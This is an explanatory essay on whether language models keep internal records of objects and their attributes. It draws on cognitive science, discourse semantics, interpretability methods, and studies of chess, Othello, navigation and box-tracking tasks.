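# Do language models represent objects and their attributes?

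## What counts as representing an object

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. People use such models to answer questions about stories, contracts and computer programs, and many of those questions concern particular things, such as a tenant, a variable or the key in the second drawer. Researchers in AI, linguistics and philosophy disagree about how the models arrive at their answers. Some think a model builds an internal record of each thing a text mentions and uses that record to answer. Others think it relies on statistical associations between words and keeps no record of the things themselves, so it will make mistakes that a human reader would not.

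Someone who reads "Ann owns a red car. Bob owns a blue van. Ann repaints her car green" can tell that Ann's car is now green and that Bob's van is still blue, although the last sentence does not mention the van. Ann, Bob, the car and the van are *entities*, or objects, which are particular people and things rather than people and vehicles in general. Colour, owner and location are *attributes*, the properties and relations that a text ascribes to an entity. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) sets the minimum for understanding at about this level, arguing that nobody understands "Robert woke up" without inferring that there is a person called Robert and that he is the one who woke up.

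A model can contain a lot of information about cars and none about Ann's car. It learns in training that cars have wheels and that many of them are red. The fact that Ann's car is red comes from one sentence, and stops being true two sentences later. The linguist Lauri Karttunen drew this distinction in his 1969 paper *Discourse Referents*. In its general sense, his example "A lion is a mighty hunter" is about lions as a kind, and gives the reader no particular lion to refer back to. The psychologist Anne Treisman made a similar distinction for vision, between reactivating a stored representation of a familiar kind of object and creating a new one for the thing now in view. The distinction matters for testing because a model can easily use general knowledge to answer a question about a particular object. If it answers "red" when asked about a fire engine, it may only be reproducing what fire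 engines are usually like.

The question is also narrower than the better-known one of whether language models have "world models". Mitchell notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that this term has no single agreed definition. She uses a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, who orders models by the questions they can help answer. A look-up table gives memorised answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, an orrery (a clockwork model of the planets) also shows how their positions change, and a simulator can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell places tracking who does what in a story at about the level of the orrery. On this scale, a system could track Ann's car through any number of repaintings without representing how paint works.

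### Object files, discourse referents and situation models

The idea of a record in this debate comes from three places. One is the *object file*, which Daniel Kahneman and Anne Treisman introduced to explain how people see a moving, changing thing as one thing. In experiments they published with Brian Gibbs in 1992, two letters appeared briefly inside two shapes and vanished, the empty shapes moved, and a letter then appeared in one of them. People named this letter faster when it matched the one they had seen earlier in that shape than when it matched the one from the other shape. Something had kept each letter linked to its shape as the shape moved. *Probing the language of perception* (Caulfield, Halberda and Green, 2026) defines an object file as a perceptual representation that sustains reference to an object over time while retaining its current and recent features. Because reference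 and features are separate parts of this definition, a car can change colour in full view and keep the same file.

Philosophers disagree about how an object file holds its contents. Green and Quilty-Dunn, in *What Is an Object File?*, argue that it uses discrete symbols for separate features and keeps different categories of feature in separate memory slots, so "green" could replace "red" in the colour slot without changing anything else. Other philosophers think that the object files of perception are more like pictures. The idea comes from vision research, and applying it to text extends it beyond that research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does this when he argues that language models lack such records.

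Linguists reached a similar idea by studying pronouns. Karttunen imagined a device that reads a text, stores its content and answers questions about it. He concluded that the device would have to build a file with a record for every individual the text mentions, containing the information the text gives about that individual. The device must also determine when to open a record. "It is black" can follow "Bill has a car" but not "Bill doesn't have a car". Karttunen therefore proposed that a phrase like "a car" establishes a *discourse referent* exactly when a later pronoun or definite phrase can refer back to it. The verb also matters, since "John managed to find an apartment" establishes a referent for "an apartment", but "John wants to catch a fish" does not establish one for "a fish". If Bill says that he saw a lion, the lion exists in the world as Bill describes it but perhaps not in the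 world as the speaker sees it, and the device has to keep the two worlds separate. A discourse referent doesn't have to exist in reality, so "Bill saw a unicorn" can establish one too.

In the early 1980s Hans Kamp and Irene Heim independently turned this into formal theories of meaning. Heim used the image of a card index, which Zeevat, in *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief*, traces to historians, who kept one card per topic with cross-references between cards. An indefinite phrase ("a car") calls for a new card, and a definite one ("the car") for an addition to an old card. The rule is rough, since a writer who has mentioned a car can refer to "the engine" without introducing it first. Fraurud (1990), in *Definiteness and the Processing of Noun Phrases in Natural Discourse*, objects to the habit of treating definite phrases with no earlier mention as a marginal case.

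The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) sets out Kamp's procedure. The hearer's representation has two parts, a set of discourse referents and a set of conditions on them. After two sentences of the story it would look like this:

- Referents: x, y, u, v
- Conditions: Ann(x), car(y), red(y), owns(x, y), Bob(u), van(v), blue(v), owns(u, v)

If the third sentence were "She repaints it green", the pronouns would introduce two new referents, s and t, and the sentence would add the condition that s repaints t green. The hearer would merge these with the existing structure, then look for antecedents and set s = x and t = y. For a negated sentence such as "Bob doesn't own a car", the procedure puts the car's referent inside a sub-structure that later pronouns cannot reach, which explains why "It is red" cannot follow.

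This basic procedure only adds conditions. After the car is repainted, red(y) remains, so unless the conditions carry times, the structure describes a car that is both red and green. Kamp designed the theory partly to handle tense. Adding new information to a record and working out what is true now are different operations, and a system could do one without the other.

The third idea comes from research on reading. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people who understand a text build a mental model of the situation it describes, in addition to remembering its sentences. In a 1998 review of research on these *situation models*, Rolf Zwaan and Gabriel Radvansky described readers as keeping track of time, place, causes, goals, and the people and objects involved. A situation model includes things that the text doesn't state. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language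 models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) gives the example of a box that contains only a key. When a character takes the key out, the reader infers at once that the box is empty.

### How good human records are

The files people keep can be incomplete or inaccurate. Fernanda Ferreira and other psychologists of language have found that readers often settle for shallow, "good-enough" interpretations. Vision is similar. In *Change blindness*, Simons and Levin describe how people fail to detect changes to objects and scenes, and conclude that we experience rich detail but do not retain it from one view to the next.

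Drożdż and Heilbron tested how well 48 native English speakers could track objects that characters move from place to place in short stories. Participants had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer a question about where one object ended up. When they had to produce the answer, they were right 87.2% of the time for one object in one place and 65.0% of the time for three objects moving among three places. When they chose between given answers, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 76.0%. Longer stories put more text between an object and the question, so the researchers also varied which object they asked about. The number of things to track made a significant difference, but how recently the story had mentioned the object did not. These figures probably overstate how well people do, since the analysis of each task excluded anyone who scored below 50% on it. A test that requires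 a language model to track objects perfectly therefore sets a higher standard than most people meet under time pressure.

### Six requirements

With that caution, the three ideas yield a list of what a system should be able to do if it represents objects.

1. It keeps similar objects apart. Ann's car and Bob's van are two things, and would still be two if Bob also drove a red car.
2. It binds each attribute to the right object. A bare collection of "red", "blue", "car" and "van" fits this story and equally well one in which Ann's car is blue.
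3. It updates attributes when events change them. After the repainting the car is green, and the van is as blue as before.
4. Its records persist. Three pages about Bob's holiday later, the car is still green and still Ann's.
5. Its records support conclusions that the text does not state. By the end of the story neither vehicle is red.
6. Its records cause its answers. If a researcher could reach into the system and change the stored colour of Ann's car to yellow, the system should answer "yellow".

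The last item has no counterpart in Karttunen's paper, because he designed his device to answer from its file. Nobody designed a language model's files, if it has any. Mitchell notes that a map or an orrery is useful only to somebody who can read it, and that it is still unclear what acts as the reader when such a model is inside a brain or a machine. A network could contain information about Ann's car that no other part of the network uses.

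Asking a model questions can test the other five requirements, but a single right answer is weak evidence. *Frege in the (Residual) Stream* (Paperno, 2026) reports experiments on spatial descriptions in which models correctly answered whether A was left of B, but then answered incorrectly when asked whether B was left of A. Tests that pair such questions are harder to pass by luck or association.

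### How a transformer carries information about a text

Testing the sixth requirement means looking inside. Almost all the models in this debate are *transformers*, a type of network that first cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position the model keeps a list of numbers, a vector, typically about 4,000 numbers long in the models Paperno describes. The vector starts out as a code for the token itself and then passes through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it:

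new vector = old vector + contribution from attention + contribution from a feed-forward block

Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*, and they call the numbers in it *activations* at a given layer and position. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine what it writes next.

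Only attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains *attention heads*. A head computes a "query" from the vector at the current position and compares it with a "key" from each position up to and including the current one. The better the match, the more of that position's content (its "value") the head copies into the current vector. In "Ann owns a red car", a head can copy information from "Ann" and "red" into the vector at "car".

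Attention heads can use only the current and earlier positions in a text. During training the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and if the position of "red" had access to "car", the model could simply copy the answer. Designers therefore block attention to later positions, and the block stays in place when people use the model. The vectors at "red" and "car" in the first sentence of the story depend only on the words up to that point, so the model cannot revise them after the third sentence as Heim's clerk would correct an old card. It has to either record the new colour at a later position or work it out when the question arrives.

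Persistence, however, is easy to achieve for anything written down. The vectors for earlier tokens remain available to every later position as long as the text fits within the model's input limit, so a model need not remember Ann's car the way a listener must. This reasoning does not cover objects that the text never explicitly mentions.

### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. To look for the colour of Ann's car, they would run the model on many stories with cars of different colours, save the vector at a chosen layer and position each time, and train the classifier to predict the colour from the vector. Then they would test it on new stories. Researchers usually use a linear probe, which does little more than look for one direction in the space of vectors for "red" and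 another for "green".

If the probe succeeds, the vector contains the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. As Paperno stresses, this does not show that the model uses the information. The vector at "car" may contain "red" only because the model attended to the neighbouring word, while the model's answer depends on something else. A more powerful probe may also work out the answer itself by combining clues that the model never combined. If a linear probe fails, the model may still represent the colour in a form that the probe cannot detect.

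Researchers test whether a model uses the information in a vector by changing the vector and seeing how the answer changes. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two inputs that end with the same question but differ in one detail, such as whether Ann's car is red or yellow. They save a vector from the "red" run and substitute it for the vector at the same layer and position in the "yellow" run, then let the model finish. If the answer moves from "yellow" towards "red", the substituted vector carried something the model uses to answer. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the model holds the colour information that affects its answer. The choice of position matters because patching at the colour word in the lowest layer only changes the text, which would shift the answer in any system that reads the word.

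Patching a whole vector also shows where the information is without showing what form it takes. In *steering*, a finer method, researchers add a single direction to the vector and check that a random direction of the same length does not have the same effect. Yingjin Song, Paperno and Albert Gatt steered models that take both images and text. For each object in a scene, they estimated a direction for its position, after subtracting what was specific to the object. They then shifted the vectors of the tokens that named the objects along this direction, leaving the image and the words unchanged. This reversed the model's answer about which object was on the left in up to 75 to 94% of cases, and random directions had far less effect. Other groups have used similar interventions to look for *binding IDs*, which are components that an entity and its attribute share. Paperno likens these to Heim's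 file cards in vector form.

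## The argument that language models have no stable objects

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who applies the idea of an object file to text, is the best-known critic of the view that language models keep such records. He set out his case in June 2025 in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. By a world model Marcus means a set of stable, lasting representations of particular entities that a system can update. On his account an ant has one, because it keeps a running record of its position as it wanders and can walk straight home. A video game has one too, since it stores where each character is. His argument about language models has four steps:

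1. Understanding a text or a situation requires persistent records of the things in it, which change when the things change.
2. Nobody can point to such a record inside a language model, or to a procedure that updates one.
3. The model must therefore reconstruct facts from correlations between pieces of language, and small details of the context affect the result.
4. This explains why a model gives inconsistent answers about the same thing, even when its training data contained the right answer many times over.

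Marcus illustrates the missing record with Mr Thompson, a character in the children's book *Farmer Boy*. A reader builds a representation of Mr Thompson, the boy Almanzo and a wallet, and of what happens between them. The programmer of a conventional story-understanding system could say where the system stores its information about Mr Thompson and which procedure changes it. Marcus says nobody can do this for a language model.

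Marcus's example of inconsistency is the American actor and comedian Harry Shearer, whom ChatGPT described as British. Wikipedia correctly says that Shearer was born in Los Angeles, and ChatGPT had presumably trained on that page and many others like it. Marcus adds that ChatGPT may call Shearer American on another day.

Marcus's main example is chess. Language models play the opening moves well, which he attributes to the many recorded games that begin the same way. By the middle of a game the position is usually new, and the models start to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it moved its queen over a knight in a game with one of his readers. Marcus concludes that the model never builds a representation of the board.

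These examples involve different kinds of memory. A model has to retain Shearer's birthplace from training, but the colour of Ann's car and the moves of a chess game are in the text it is given. A model could be unreliable about Shearer and still keep track of Ann's car, so the chess example bears more directly than the Shearer example on whether models keep track of objects in a text.

### Loose pieces and flat lists

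Two other writers reach similar conclusions with different arguments. In *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*, John Wentworth (2025) compares a language model to a bag of pictures, each showing a small part of a world map. A person would fit the pictures into one map. Wentworth suggests that the model keeps them separate and links three or four when a question requires it, so it would never detect that the pieces could not all belong to the same map. He has seen something similar in mathematical proofs, where a model defines a symbol one way and later uses it as if it meant something else.

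On this view, a model might say that Ann's car is green and, later in the same answer, list it among the red vehicles. Wentworth allows for more than Marcus does, since each piece could be a small, accurate record. He describes this as an intuition he has in his more sceptical moods, and he grants that larger models assemble larger consistent pieces. Several commenters on his post replied that humans are inconsistent in the same way. One had played a video game for dozens of hours before noticing that two of his rules of thumb contradicted each other.

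In *What Do Language Models Model?*, the philosopher Colin Klein (2025) argues from the design of the transformer that it supports no format richer than a list. A representation's *format* is how it is structured, regardless of what it is about. A set has no order, a list has one, and a tree or a graph has more structure than a list. Klein takes cognitive science to have shown that human language processing needs formats richer than a list.

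His argument rests on what stays the same when a transformer's input changes. Apart from the causal mask, the basic operations treat the vectors as an unordered collection, so shuffling the input vectors shuffles the outputs in the same way. The mask adds an order by blocking attention to later positions, which keeps later words from changing the vectors of earlier ones.

Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". The word "fish" names an activity in the first sentence and an animal in the second, but the vectors for "To fish" are the same in both. A system that builds a syntactic tree would go back and attach "fish" correctly after reading the rest of the sentence, but a transformer cannot do this. Klein acknowledges that each later position could instead carry information about the whole structure so far, though he sees no obvious mechanism for it and thinks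 it would require too much of each position.

This argument against records of objects is weaker than it first appears. Klein describes how programmers build a graph from look-up tables, a format he ranks below lists, by adding procedures that keep the tables consistent. A simple basic format therefore does not rule out a richer one built on top of it, and experiments would have to test whether a trained model has learned suitable procedures. Objects may not need much structure anyway. Kamp's theory represents the story about Ann and Bob as a set of referents and a set of conditions linked by shared variables such as x and y. A model could store something similar as a flat collection of entries with matching labels. Klein's limit would matter more for negation or for Bob's beliefs about the car, which require one structure inside another. Klein also describes his paper as an unfinished draft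 that he is not entirely happy with, and he takes its examples from the first GPT model.

### Whether a record has to be something one can point to

Marcus's first step, that understanding needs updatable records, is plausible for a listener, who hears each sentence once, but less obvious for a transformer, which can consult the whole text at every step. A model could store "red" and "repaints green" separately and work out the car's current colour when a question arrives. It could then answer every question correctly without an updated record of the car. Marcus needs to show that models work out such answers badly, or that working them out is not enough for understanding.

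Marcus's claim that nobody can point to a record is true in the sense that engineers did not write a data structure for Mr Thompson into any language model. But nobody can point to a record of Mr Thompson in a reader's brain either, and psychologists inferred that people have object files from how quickly they named letters. The definitions of a world model that Mitchell collects in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* require it to capture something causal and abstract about the world, but neither they nor Marcus's own definition requires an explicit data structure.

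In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) draw five conditions for representation from philosophical theories. An internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, help cause the system's behaviour, and take part in reasoning of a recognisable kind. Its structure must mirror the structure of what it represents. It must also have come about through selection, as the toad's response to small, dark, moving things did through evolution. They argue that language models meet all five conditions, counting training as a kind of selection.

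However, much of their evidence concerns general knowledge. For example, after researchers gave GPT-3 the numerical codes for some reddish colours, it predicted the codes for blues. That suggests the model has a structured representation of colours, but it leaves open whether the model can keep track of the colour of a particular object, such as Ann's car.

Marcus accepts that models contain information about the world. In a 2023 post he discussed a study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to read the locations of cities from a model's activations. He had little doubt about the results but denied that they amounted to a map, partly because the probes had placed some North American cities in the Atlantic. His co-author Ernest Davis proposed asking the model for the distance between a misplaced city and a correctly placed one. If the answer does not fit the wrong location, the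 model is not using the map. This test is close to Goldstein and Levinstein's condition that a representation must cause behaviour, so the two sides agree that a successful probe is not enough to show that a model represents something.

### A board game and a street map

The one result that Marcus calls solid comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or that there was a board. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

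Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe might have learned the rules of Othello and calculated the board from the list of moves. Li's group addressed this possibility by editing the activations so that a square changed colour. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for boards that no legal game could produce. The model therefore kept a record of particular objects in this small world and used it. Adam Karvonen reported probing and editing results for chess in 2024, using a small model trained on game transcripts, although Marcus wrote in 2025 that he knew of no similar finding in a game more complicated than Othello.

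Even if a model keeps a record of objects, that record may be unreliable. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that legal moves are poor evidence of a reliable record. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

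Their own tests compare whole continuations. If two histories lead to the same situation, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, the model should correctly identify continuations that are possible after one but not the other. For example, if one story says that Ann's red car became green and another says that it was always green, questions about its present colour should get the same answers in both. If the car stays red in a third story, some of those answers should differ.

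Vafa's group applied these tests to transformers it had trained on routes through Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each route gave a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east". One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from 91 million random walks. All three did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and probes could identify the current intersection in over 90% of cases. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

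The models did less well on the new tests. One test measured whether a model treated two routes alike when they led to the same place and had the same destination ahead. The models trained on shortest routes and altered distances scored 0.10 and 0.05 out of 1. The random-walk model scored 0.50, although it was almost perfect at telling different situations apart. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the routes that the random-walk model generated. That map had streets running in physically impossible directions and crossing over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, and the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

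The incoherence had practical effects. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with other legal turns, the share of journeys it completed validly fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. By contrast, the random-walk model still completed 74% of journeys when they replaced 75% of its turns.

Vafa's group also tested two of Li's Othello models, which had looked equally good in earlier tests. The one trained on synthetic games did well, but the one trained on championship games treated most pairs of openings that led to the same board as if they led to different boards, and it failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves. Training data therefore seems to matter a great deal. Championship games and shortest routes cover a narrow part of what is possible, and a model can predict them well using patterns that hold only there.

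These results support the critics on reliability, but they do not show that the models had no records. The test of equal treatment used by Vafa's group is strict, since a pair of routes fails if the model allows even one continuation after one route that it rejects after the other. And a probe found the right intersection 99% of the time, so the model's internal state contains information about the intersection. The random-walk model looks more like Wentworth's bag of pieces than like a system with no map.

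### How legally models play chess in 2026

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested Marcus's suggestion that models play by familiarity. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds. The familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The less familiar ones came from playing ten random legal moves for each side. The rest had pieces placed on the board at random. They gave the model each position in a standard text notation and asked for the best move.

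GPT-5 with minimal reasoning chose a legal move in 97% of the familiar positions, 79% of the less familiar ones and 35% of the scattered ones. With moderate reasoning, it did so in 100%, 100% and 87.6%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, at their lowest reasoning settings, chose illegal moves in at most 2.2% of familiar positions but in 51.6% and 72.0% of scattered ones. (An output limit cut off many of Claude's answers, and excluding those lowers its rate of illegal moves to 54.3%.) The rules are the same in every position, so Pleiss and colleagues take the decline as evidence that the models have not fully learned them. They argue that an experienced person would slow down on a strange board but not break more rules, though they did not test people on these positions.

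The decline fits Marcus's account of where models go wrong. It is weaker evidence about whether models keep records of objects, because the prompt gave the complete position and the models did not have to remember where any piece stood. The models also had more to work out in the scattered positions. The side to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check may only make moves that end the check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning broke the rules in 21.9% of the scattered positions where it was in check and in 0.9% of those where it was not. Most of its remaining errors were therefore failures to work out from the board that its king was under attack or how to answer the attack legally.

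Newer models rarely make illegal moves in ordinary games. In November 2026, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* reported that 99.8% of Gemini 4 Carbon's moves were legal at the first attempt, compared with 99.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, each at its best-rated setting. Marcus's observation that models often get lost by the middle of a game no longer describes the best of them. They are still less dependable than a simple chess program, which never makes an illegal move. If errors were independent, a model whose moves were legal 99.5% of the time would try at least one illegal move in about 18% of games in which it made 40 moves. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that does no step-by-step reasoning, also did well, scoring 99.6%, while the closely related GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 47.8%.

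Before every move, chessbenchllm shows the model the current position and the moves so far. Because the website keeps this record, even a perfect score would not show that the model keeps its own record of the board, and poor play would not show that it lacks one. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) let more than 50 models request a list of legal moves during a game. Only the most powerful reasoning models could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. The others played badly even though they had accurate information available.

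An error can therefore have at least three causes: the model never stored the information, stored it wrongly, or stored it correctly and failed to use it. Marcus mentions a case of the third kind in a footnote, citing work by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, according to which models can encode simple facts from a text faithfully and yet fail to reproduce them faithfully. He expects the encoding itself to fail for more complicated facts and for facts that change. That prediction is reasonable, but it is a different claim from saying that there are no records. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the writer Scott Alexander argues that human world models are also messy patterns of thought that come close to the ideal only when they work well, so occasional absurd mistakes cannot show that a system has no world model.

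### Symbols that keep their meaning

Wentworth's remark about proofs quickly became outdated. A symbol in a proof is much like Ann's car. The writer introduces it, gives it properties, and must still mean the same thing by it 50 pages later. By late 2026 AI systems were proving new theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. Lean ties each symbol to one definition and rejects any step that uses it inconsistently.

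These proofs show that systems built on language models can produce very large, consistent pieces of reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that models can link only three or four pieces at a time. They show less about what happens inside the model, because Lean keeps the list of definitions and reports mistakes, so a model that confused its symbols in most drafts could still succeed by trying again. Someone who replied to Wentworth had suggested a simple version of this, in which every prompt includes a running list of definitions. Marcus could welcome the result, since he has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbolic structures. A proof that a model wrote in one attempt, without a checker or notes, would be better evidence that the model had kept the symbols distinct.

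### Predictions that separate the views

If models answer from correlations alone, their errors should depend mainly on how unusual a text is. They should do worse when Ann paints her car with soup than when she paints it green, even though the number of objects and events is the same. If models keep records of objects that sometimes fail, their errors should depend more on how many objects there are and how often they change, as errors did for the people Drożdż and Heilbron tested. Researchers can vary both the unusualness of the text and the number of objects and changes in tests where a model tracks objects moved between boxes.

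In his 2023 post, Marcus conjectured that if someone paused a game of chess after 37 moves, ChatGPT could not reliably say how many white bishops were left or what had happened to a captured pawn. Such questions are a better test than asking for a legal move, provided that the model sees only the list of moves. A model with a record of the board could use it to answer any question about the pieces, while a habit of predicting moves would help only with the next move. A model that reasons at length could pass by replaying the game in writing, so the test is most informative about internal records when the model has to answer at once.

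Editing a model's activations could show whether it has a single record of an object or the loose pieces Wentworth describes. Suppose researchers change the stored colour of Ann's car from green to blue. If the model has one record of the car, its answers should now be that the car is blue, that it matches Bob's van and that nobody in the story owns anything green. If it has several unconnected pieces, only some of these answers should change. One of Wentworth's commenters proposed a test that needs no access to the activations. Researchers would mix together the sentences of two proofs that use the same variable names, then ask a model to reconstruct both proofs.

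Klein thinks the important cases are those with one structure inside another. Suppose the story adds that Bob still thinks Ann's car is red. If researchers could find and change the colour in Bob's belief without affecting the model's answers about the car itself, that would be evidence against the claim that transformers support nothing richer than a list.

No test that relies on a written story can fully rule out the shopkeeper's method of adding up the payments whenever someone asks. Ruling it out requires an object the text never describes, such as one a model has secretly chosen in a guessing game, because the model then has no written history from which to work out the answer.

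## Tests that ask a model to follow objects through a text

One way to test whether a model keeps track of objects is to give it a story and ask about their state at the end. However, a model can often answer correctly without following the story. Suppose the story is "Ann has a red car. Bob has a blue van. Ann paints her car green." If the question is "What colour is Bob's van?", the model can copy "blue" from the second sentence, because nothing happens to the van afterwards. "What colour is Ann's car?" is a better question, because copying from the first sentence gives the wrong answer, "red". But a model could still get this right by always choosing the last colour in the story. A model can also rely on general knowledge, for example by answering that a fire engine is red without using the story.

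In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) found that most of the apparent success in an earlier probing study came from containers that had not changed or had ended up empty. They then drew up four conditions for a fair test.

1. The states a model has to report should not be ones that are common in its training text.
2. No single word or phrase should give the answer away. "Drain the beaker" does, because the beaker is then empty whatever was in it before.
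3. If researchers show the model solved examples, or train it on them, those examples should share few words with the test.
4. A model should not be able to pass by taking an answer from the examples and putting new nouns into it.

### The boxes task

Their own test describes seven boxes, each holding up to three everyday objects, followed by up to 12 operations that put objects into a box, remove them or move them to another box. A program picks the objects and operations at random, so general knowledge about an object doesn't help the model locate it. The model must then complete a sentence such as "Box 6 contains". The answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others.

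In one of their examples, Box 0 starts with a painting, Box 1 with a bell, Box 2 with a guitar, Box 3 with an egg, a mirror and a sheet, Box 4 with a chemical, Box 5 with a disk and a wire, and Box 6 with a glass and a knife. Five things then happen:

1. The glass moves from Box 6 to Box 4.
2. A gift goes into Box 5.
3. The guitar moves from Box 2 to Box 6.
4. Some milk goes into Box 4.
5. The mirror and the sheet come out of Box 3.

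Box 6 starts with the glass and the knife, loses the glass at step 1 and gains the guitar at step 3, so it ends up with the knife and the guitar. The contents of other boxes are much easier to work out. The table shows how well a model would do by repeating the first description of each box, or by listing every object the text mentions together with that box.

| Box | Contents at the end | Repeating the first description | Listing everything mentioned with the box |
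|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | painting | right | right |
| 1 | bell | right | right |
| 2 | nothing | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | egg | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | chemical, glass, milk | wrong | right |
| 5 | disk, wire, gift | wrong | right |
| 6 | knife, guitar | wrong | wrong |

Only Boxes 2, 3 and 6 require the model to work out that something has left. Later models still had trouble with removal. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced failures to how models process removal internally.

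Each operation affects at most two boxes, so a model can answer many of the questions by copying. Kim and Schuster therefore reported accuracy separately by the number of operations that had affected the box. They also compared the models with a program that guesses up to three objects from those mentioned with the box. For Box 6, it would choose among the glass, the knife and the guitar, so it is much harder to beat than a program that guesses from all the objects in the text.

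Two variants make listing less useful. In one, an instruction such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6" does not name the objects, so the model has to use the fact that Box 2 held the tea. In the other, Box 0 holds a red guitar and Box 2 holds a blue one, and the text says only that "the guitar" moves from Box 2. The model has to answer that the blue guitar moved.

### Early results and the effect of code

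Kim and Schuster ran the test in early 2023, giving each model two solved examples and then a new problem. Most models failed. Flan-T5 and GPT-3 mostly repeated the first description, so they scored well on unchanged boxes and very poorly on the rest. GPT-3.5 was the only model in this comparison that consistently beat the guessing program. Even after seven operations on the same box, it gave the exact contents more than a quarter of the time. Its accuracy fell only slightly when the solved examples used different objects and wording from the test, so it was probably not just imitating the examples' pattern. It also beat the guessing program at first on the two harder variants, but its advantage shrank quickly with more operations. GPT-4 did considerably better on all versions, though its accuracy also fell with each further operation.

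The researchers then trained a much smaller model, T5, on the task. It became almost perfect on new problems in the same format. An identical network that started from random values, with no earlier training on text, mostly answered that the boxes were empty, so what T5 had learned from ordinary text helped it to learn the task. After training on problems with at most two operations, T5 still got more than 45% of the longer ones right. But its accuracy dropped sharply when the test problems were worded differently from the training problems, and it did no better than guessing when they were also longer.

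OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, unlike GPT-3, on large amounts of computer code as well as text. Kim and Schuster hypothesized that the code helped GPT-3.5 learn to keep track of objects. To predict the next line of a program, a model has to work out each variable's current value, and a variable that changes from "red" to "green" is much like Ann's car. However, OpenAI had published little about these models, so other differences between them could have been responsible.

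*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested the hypothesis by comparing open models with versions of the same models that had been trained further on code. The extra training clearly helped the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. It made little difference to the smallest Llama 2 model or to Gemma. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit, but some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets, so the comparison was uneven. The best model, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on both code and instructions, correctly gave the contents of 64.9% of the boxes whose contents had changed.

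The same study shows that an overall score can mislead. The original Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored 97.9% on untouched boxes and 4.3% on changed ones, where the guessing program did at least as well. Its score on all boxes together was 28.7%, which might wrongly suggest a limited ability to track objects.

### Stories in place of boxes

Drożdż and Heilbron think the boxes task is more like solving a puzzle or running a program than reading. In their stories, somebody tidies a room, and the stories have five levels of complexity. At the first level, the person puts one object in one place, and at the second, they then move it to another. The third level has two objects and three places, the fourth has three objects whose movements are interleaved, and the fifth has four objects and four places. In one fourth-level story, Anna puts a postcard into a box, notices a scarf in a basket,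 moves the scarf to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts the watch into the box. The question is where the postcard is.

The human readers saw only the first four levels. Their accuracy on open recall fell from 87.2% to 65.0%, and each additional level reduced their odds of a correct answer by about a third. The researchers tested the models in two ways. In the explicit test, the model had to write the name of the place. In the implicit test, they checked which of two possible next sentences the model gave the higher probability: one in which the character later picks up the object from the place where it is, or one in which she picks it up from somewhere else. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The implicit test suits *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have not been further trained to answer questions.

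Pythia is a family of base models that differ mainly in size. On the implicit test, their accuracy rose steadily from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, barely better than guessing, to 89.6% at 12 billion. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, Pythia matches human performance at 410 million parameters. People averaged 79.3% when they chose between answers. The OLMo 2 family also improved with size up to 13 billion parameters, and extra objects and moves hurt the larger models less. Its largest base model, with 32 billion parameters, did worse than the one with 13 billion, and the researchers suspect that changes in training were the cause. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, stayed near 100% at every level on both tests.

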